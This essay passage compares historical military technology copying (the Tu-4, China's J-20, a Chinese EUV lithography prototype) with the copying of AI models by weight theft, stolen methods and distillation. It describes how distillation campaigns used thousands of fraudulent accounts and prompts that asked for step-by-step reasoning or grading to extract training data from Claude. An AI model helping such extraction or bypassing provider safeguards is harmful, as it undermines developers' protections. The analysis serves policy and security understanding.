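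Gilli and Gilli chose China as their main case because copying ought to have been easy for it. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. China had also obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, hired former engineers of Western companies, and built Russian Su-27 fighters under licence. It still took about twenty years to bring its own stealth fighter, the J-20, into service, as long as the Americans had taken with the F-22. The J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli describe it as underpowered and easier to detect from the sides and rear. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, yet the engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015 and engineers could not find out why.

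China's experience with older aircraft is closer to the Tu-4 case, because China had complete examples to copy. It broke its licence agreement and built a version of the Su-27 with Chinese engines, which at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, against 400 for the Russian ones. The J-15, which China reverse-engineered from a Russian naval fighter bought in Ukraine, could take off from a carrier with at most half its fuel or four missiles.

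The article puts the J-20 at $100–120 million and the F-22 at $143 million and concludes that imitation saved only 14 to 20 per cent, but those prices give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. Even 30 per cent is modest for an aircraft that the article rates as inferior.

In the article's most telling example, the United States tried in the 1990s and again in 2005 to reproduce a material, code-named Fogbank, that it had made for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. Few records survived, and most of the staff had retired or left. Making the material again took ten years of work and more than $90 million. If the original maker can lose tacit knowledge of its own product, a rival with a stolen drawing may well lack it too.

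The article provoked a debate, which Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued in the same journal in *Correspondence* (2019). Another critic, the political scientist Robert Farley, objected that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that second place may be worth little when aircraft must hide from radar, because a small defect can give them away. Their answer is fair about combat but less convincing about copying, because a country can gain a great deal from imitation without drawing level. By their standard, the Tu-4 would be a failure too, because the Americans had a better bomber when the Tu-4 entered service.

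Events have since weakened Gilli and Gilli's evidence on China, but not their theory. China has fitted the J-20 with the WS-15, the powerful engine it had long lacked, according to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Might Be a Flying 'Paper Tiger'*. In December 2024, footage of two new tailless stealth aircraft appeared within hours of each other. In *The J-36 and Shenyang Stealth Fighters*, Erickson (2024) calls them a great aerospace leap. Gilli and Gilli had said that China would first have to go through long and expensive trial and error, which it did, and never that it was bound to fail. But readers who took their article as a promise of lasting American superiority now have reason to be less sure of it.

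Knowing how to use a weapon is even harder to copy. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports on a US Air Force analysis, which found that Chinese experts attribute American success with stealth to advanced technology. According to the analysis, that success came from using stealth as one part of an integrated air campaign. The Air Force has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, because an observer can examine a crashed F-117 more easily than the planning behind its missions.

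### A prototype for making the best chips

A Chinese project now faces the difficulties of both cases. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and export controls keep them out of China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype machine early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and could generate the light, but had not yet produced a working chip.

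Former ASML engineers had built it, partly with components from older ASML machines that China obtained on the second-hand market. Tupolev's agents had also bought tyres second-hand, but he had no one from Boeing. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to copying, the obvious remedy is to hire people who have it, and the project tests how much a small number of them can achieve. The hardest remaining problem was the optics, which ASML gets from the German firm Zeiss, so knowing how ASML assembles a machine would not be enough.

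The Chinese government wanted working chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with the technology came in 2019. If China meets either date, it will have gone from prototype to chips in three to five years, compared with eighteen for ASML, but it will still be nine to eleven years behind. ASML has already begun delivering the next generation of machines.

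## The precedent applied to stolen and copied AI models

Writers on AI seldom if ever cite the Tu-4 by name, so testing it as a precedent means reconstructing the argument. The argument is roughly that a capable follower catches up fast once it obtains a finished example of the leader's technology. Since rivals can obtain AI models, a lead in AI would last only as long as the leader's security does.

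The Tu-4 is weaker evidence for rapid catch-up through copying than people might expect, because it first flew 56 months after the B-29, when the Americans were already replacing the original. But copying a model file is far easier than copying a bomber. A rival could also take the methods that produced the model, a large collection of its answers, or the design of the chips it runs on. The Tu-4 is a good precedent for only some of these kinds of copying.

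### Stolen weights

Someone who copies a weights file has an exact copy of the model, with nothing to re-engineer or manufacture. Tupolev's engineers had to rework the B-29's aluminium skin to suit Soviet mills, and hundreds of factories had to learn to make the parts. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a thief can run a stolen model, train it further and profit from it without doing any research. The Soviet Union waited four years or more after the first B-29 landed for a fleet it could rely on, whereas a thief who already had suitable chips might have the model running within days.

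A model's weights are easier to guard than the B-29 was. The bomber was useful only if it flew within reach of Japan, which also put it within reach of Vladivostok. A model can stay in one building while millions of people send it questions.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, relies on this difference in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He argues, against those he calls "security doomers", that companies could protect AI systems from a determined state without slowing research too much for the effort to be worthwhile. A model with a trillion parameters fills a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to the file, even inside the company, so engineers can limit what leaves the data centre, and how fast. Brundage compares the weights to the private keys that secure internet commerce, which would be worth billions to a thief but which their owners routinely keep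 safe. He concedes that attackers need to succeed only once and that states will pay heavily. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. When he wrote, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he thought that companies' actual defences would not stop the best state attackers.

Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that a state or rival company has stolen the weights of a leading model. In a related case, a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing confidential AI technology for China's benefit (Axios, reposted by Currier, 2026). The files he stole described chips and data-centre software, not model weights.

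### Algorithmic secrets

Measuring a B-29 panel did not show Tupolev's teams how Boeing had calculated the loads. The equivalent knowledge in AI is unpublished methods for training better models, or for training them with less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of such methods with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. A rival that had stolen this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to run, but it could have improved every model it trained from then on.

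The same report's figures help show how much such secrets are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold drop each year. A follower who stole a year's worth of methods could therefore match a given model with about a third of the computing power. The computing power used to train the leading models also grew about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increased effective computing power about fifteenfold a year, and better methods account for about two-fifths of that increase on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from more and better chips, which a thief of methods does not get. The balance may have shifted since 2023.

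Methods are hard to protect because they are in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable are also short enough to explain in conversation. Participants in a RAND workshop said that the attention mechanism, the idea behind the design of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Soviet engineers, by contrast, could not have learned Texas Instruments' know-how from a sentence or from the chip itself. Other AI methods are more like that know-how, such as a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code.

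Brundage suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and would concentrate on protecting the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary precautions, chiefly dividing up information so that fewer people know all of it, but they accept that keeping out the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel, which would change how a laboratory works. They and Brundage therefore disagree mostly about whether partial protection is worth having. Both think a stolen method is of little use without the chips to run it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that data and engineers are also needed, which is close to what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity.

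### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so a rival can do it as a paying customer. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from theft and that distillation bypasses those defences.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its model Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which makes good training material. Others had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training.

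The closest equivalent in 1945 to copying a model through its answers was Semyon Reidel's test flying, from which the Soviet navy learned how a B-29 performed without taking it apart. Nobody could build a bomber from flight data, but developers can train a model on another model's answers. They can also keep copying the leader's newer models, whereas Tupolev had three bombers from 1944 and never got a B-36. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

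*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had told American senators of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026). These numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused laboratories and supports export controls. They count exchanges and don't measure how much the laboratories' models improved as a result.

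The American government has taken the same side. The White House science office issued a memo on distillation in April 2026. According to another report that Currier reposted, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, said that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory, which named six Chinese firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

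Some of the agencies' evidence is careless. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out months after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so they could only have helped train later versions. The wider charge may still be true, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the details.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This mostly defends the practice rather than denying that it took place. The accused companies seem to have said little. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims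 against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted a former research director at another Chinese AI company, who accused Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder.

Some of the evidence comes from Chinese documents rather than from the accusers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Soviet chipmakers had ended up in much the same position.

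A follower can gain from distillation without catching up with the leader. A separate Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own. The Tu-4 likewise helped the Soviet air force, which had almost no heavy bombers.

Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, although it can breach a provider's terms of use. American politicians tend to blur the difference between distillation and the theft of weights. For example, IAPS's *Scaling Securely* lists a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act among the measures against distillation. The difference matters for the precedent because a thief who has the weights has all of the model's capabilities, while a distiller has only what its own model learned from a sample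 of the original's outputs.

### Chips and the next model

Copying chips is the route most like copying the bomber, because the follower has to manufacture a physical object to fine tolerances. It is also the slowest route. China's prototype lithography machine will not produce working chips before 2028, even on the government's schedule.

A thief who lacks chips cannot do much with stolen weights. In *The State of Chinese AI* (November 2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern guessed that mainland China had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, but scattered in lots of a dozen here and a thousand there. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips working together in one place for months. Running a finished model takes far fewer, so a thief could still use a stolen model on scattered chips. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies the thief could run and delay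 training a better model. Large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, according to Anthropic. Sytsma (2026) concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls can delay AI's spread but may not contain it permanently.

The leader also keeps advancing after a theft. If the theft cuts the lag to zero and the follower then advances at half the leader's pace, the lag is three months again after six months. A follower moving at a fraction *r* of the leader's pace is (1 − *r*)*t* months behind after *t* months. If a follower at half the leader's pace steals the newest model every six months, its lag never exceeds three months and averages six weeks.

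The assumption that the follower moves at half the leader's pace is open to challenge. A follower that stays three months behind is moving as fast as the leader, and might continue to do so after a theft. But part of its speed comes from seeing which of the leader's ideas worked, and once it draws level it has to find the next ideas itself. The Soviet aircraft industry managed something close to a steady lag with the Tu-16.

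A good reply to all this is that an AI model can help to build its successor, whereas a B-29 could not help to design a B-47. Rivals already use the leaders' models in this way. The NSA, CISA and the FBI report that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development. If a rival stole one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic could not stop the rival's use of it by closing an account.

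In the example, a stolen model raises *r* by an amount that depends on what the follower lacked. Suppose that a model can do nearly all the work of AI research, that progress then depends only on computing power, and that the leader needs four months to build the next model. A follower with the same model and a fifth of the chips needs 20 months. By then the leader has had the new model for 16 months and has probably built others. The theft has still saved the follower the time it would have needed to build the first model. But the leader can run that model on more chips, so theft helps most when the follower has plenty of chips but lacks ideas.

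### Racing and fast following

Gwern doubts that a country gains much by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reposts his argument. Drawing on the physicist Steve Hsu, Gwern wrote that China was not racing, because its leaders were confident that they could catch up later and sell the results more cheaply. If the United States raced anyway and won, it would show everyone else that AGI was possible and give them something to "borrow/steal/imitate". He expected the winner's lead to last a year or two at most and asked what the winner would do with that time. It could sabotage its rivals, lobby for a ban, sell them licences or enjoy the economic growth, but he did not think that advocates of racing had chosen among these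 options.

The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, but did not use that time to stop the Soviet programme.

Gwern's account of China is weaker. A reader quoted the transcript of Hsu's remarks, where Hsu described national plans for data centres and chips. Hsu then added that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI. This undermines the claim that only one side was racing, but not Gwern's point about imitation, since a country can race and copy at the same time.

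In *The State of Chinese AI*, from the same month, he argued that China would reach each milestone only after the leaders had moved on, and would "somehow" always be six months behind. He called this an extreme case for the sake of argument and did not hold it very firmly. He proposed checking after 18 months whether people were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better. Those 18 months have passed, and the strongest public models are still American. But he had also expected "no exciting new models", and Chinese companies now make the best models with downloadable weights.

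Some people in AI safety argue that easy theft might do good by discouraging races, since a country has less reason to race if its rival can have the result almost at once. Espionage also lets rivals inspect each other's models, so they need not assume the worst, much as nuclear powers are calmer when they can count each other's warheads. Critics answer that companies build models mainly to sell them, and that the risk of theft has not stopped them. They add that stealing a model, unlike counting warheads, gives the rival the technology itself. They worry most about a rival stealing a model that greatly speeds up AI research just before the leader tightens its security. The leader would then have to hurry to stay ahead, when it might otherwise have used its lead for safety work or negotiation.

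The Tu-4 does little to settle this dispute. American officials did not believe that Soviet industry could copy the B-29, so fear of copying can hardly have affected how fast the United States built its successors. Recent evidence suggests the critics are right about companies, since Anthropic reported copying on a huge scale in 2026 and kept releasing stronger models.

### The lag in late 2026

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models without them. The research group Epoch AI put the gap for cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Both gaps are much shorter than the Tu-4's 56 months, but AI also advances much faster. At the fifteenfold annual growth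 implied by the RAND report's figures, effective computing power doubles in three months and grows four- or fivefold in six or seven. Neither estimate covers models that the leading companies have built but not released.

The two figures also don't show how much of the catching up is due to copying. A lag of three months could result from distillation, published research, good engineering or the leader's delay in releasing its best work. To isolate the effect of copying, we would need to know how the follower would have done without it. The American agencies say, for example, that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the line that includes Raschka's three-month model. Even if they are right, we don't know whether Kimi would otherwise have been four months behind or twelve.

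People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer. EconoTimes notes that the published accusations do not quantify how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

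Costs are also a poor guide. DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate of about $1.6 billion for the company's server spending. The smaller figure leaves out most of the earlier work, as does the usual two-year figure for the Tu-4.

Better evidence may come from Anthropic's countermeasures. In October 2026 the company said early results showed that its safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If other American companies achieve similar cuts and Chinese models still keep pace over the following year, distillation was probably never the main reason for their progress. A widening gap would support the American official's view, though tighter limits on chips could also widen it.
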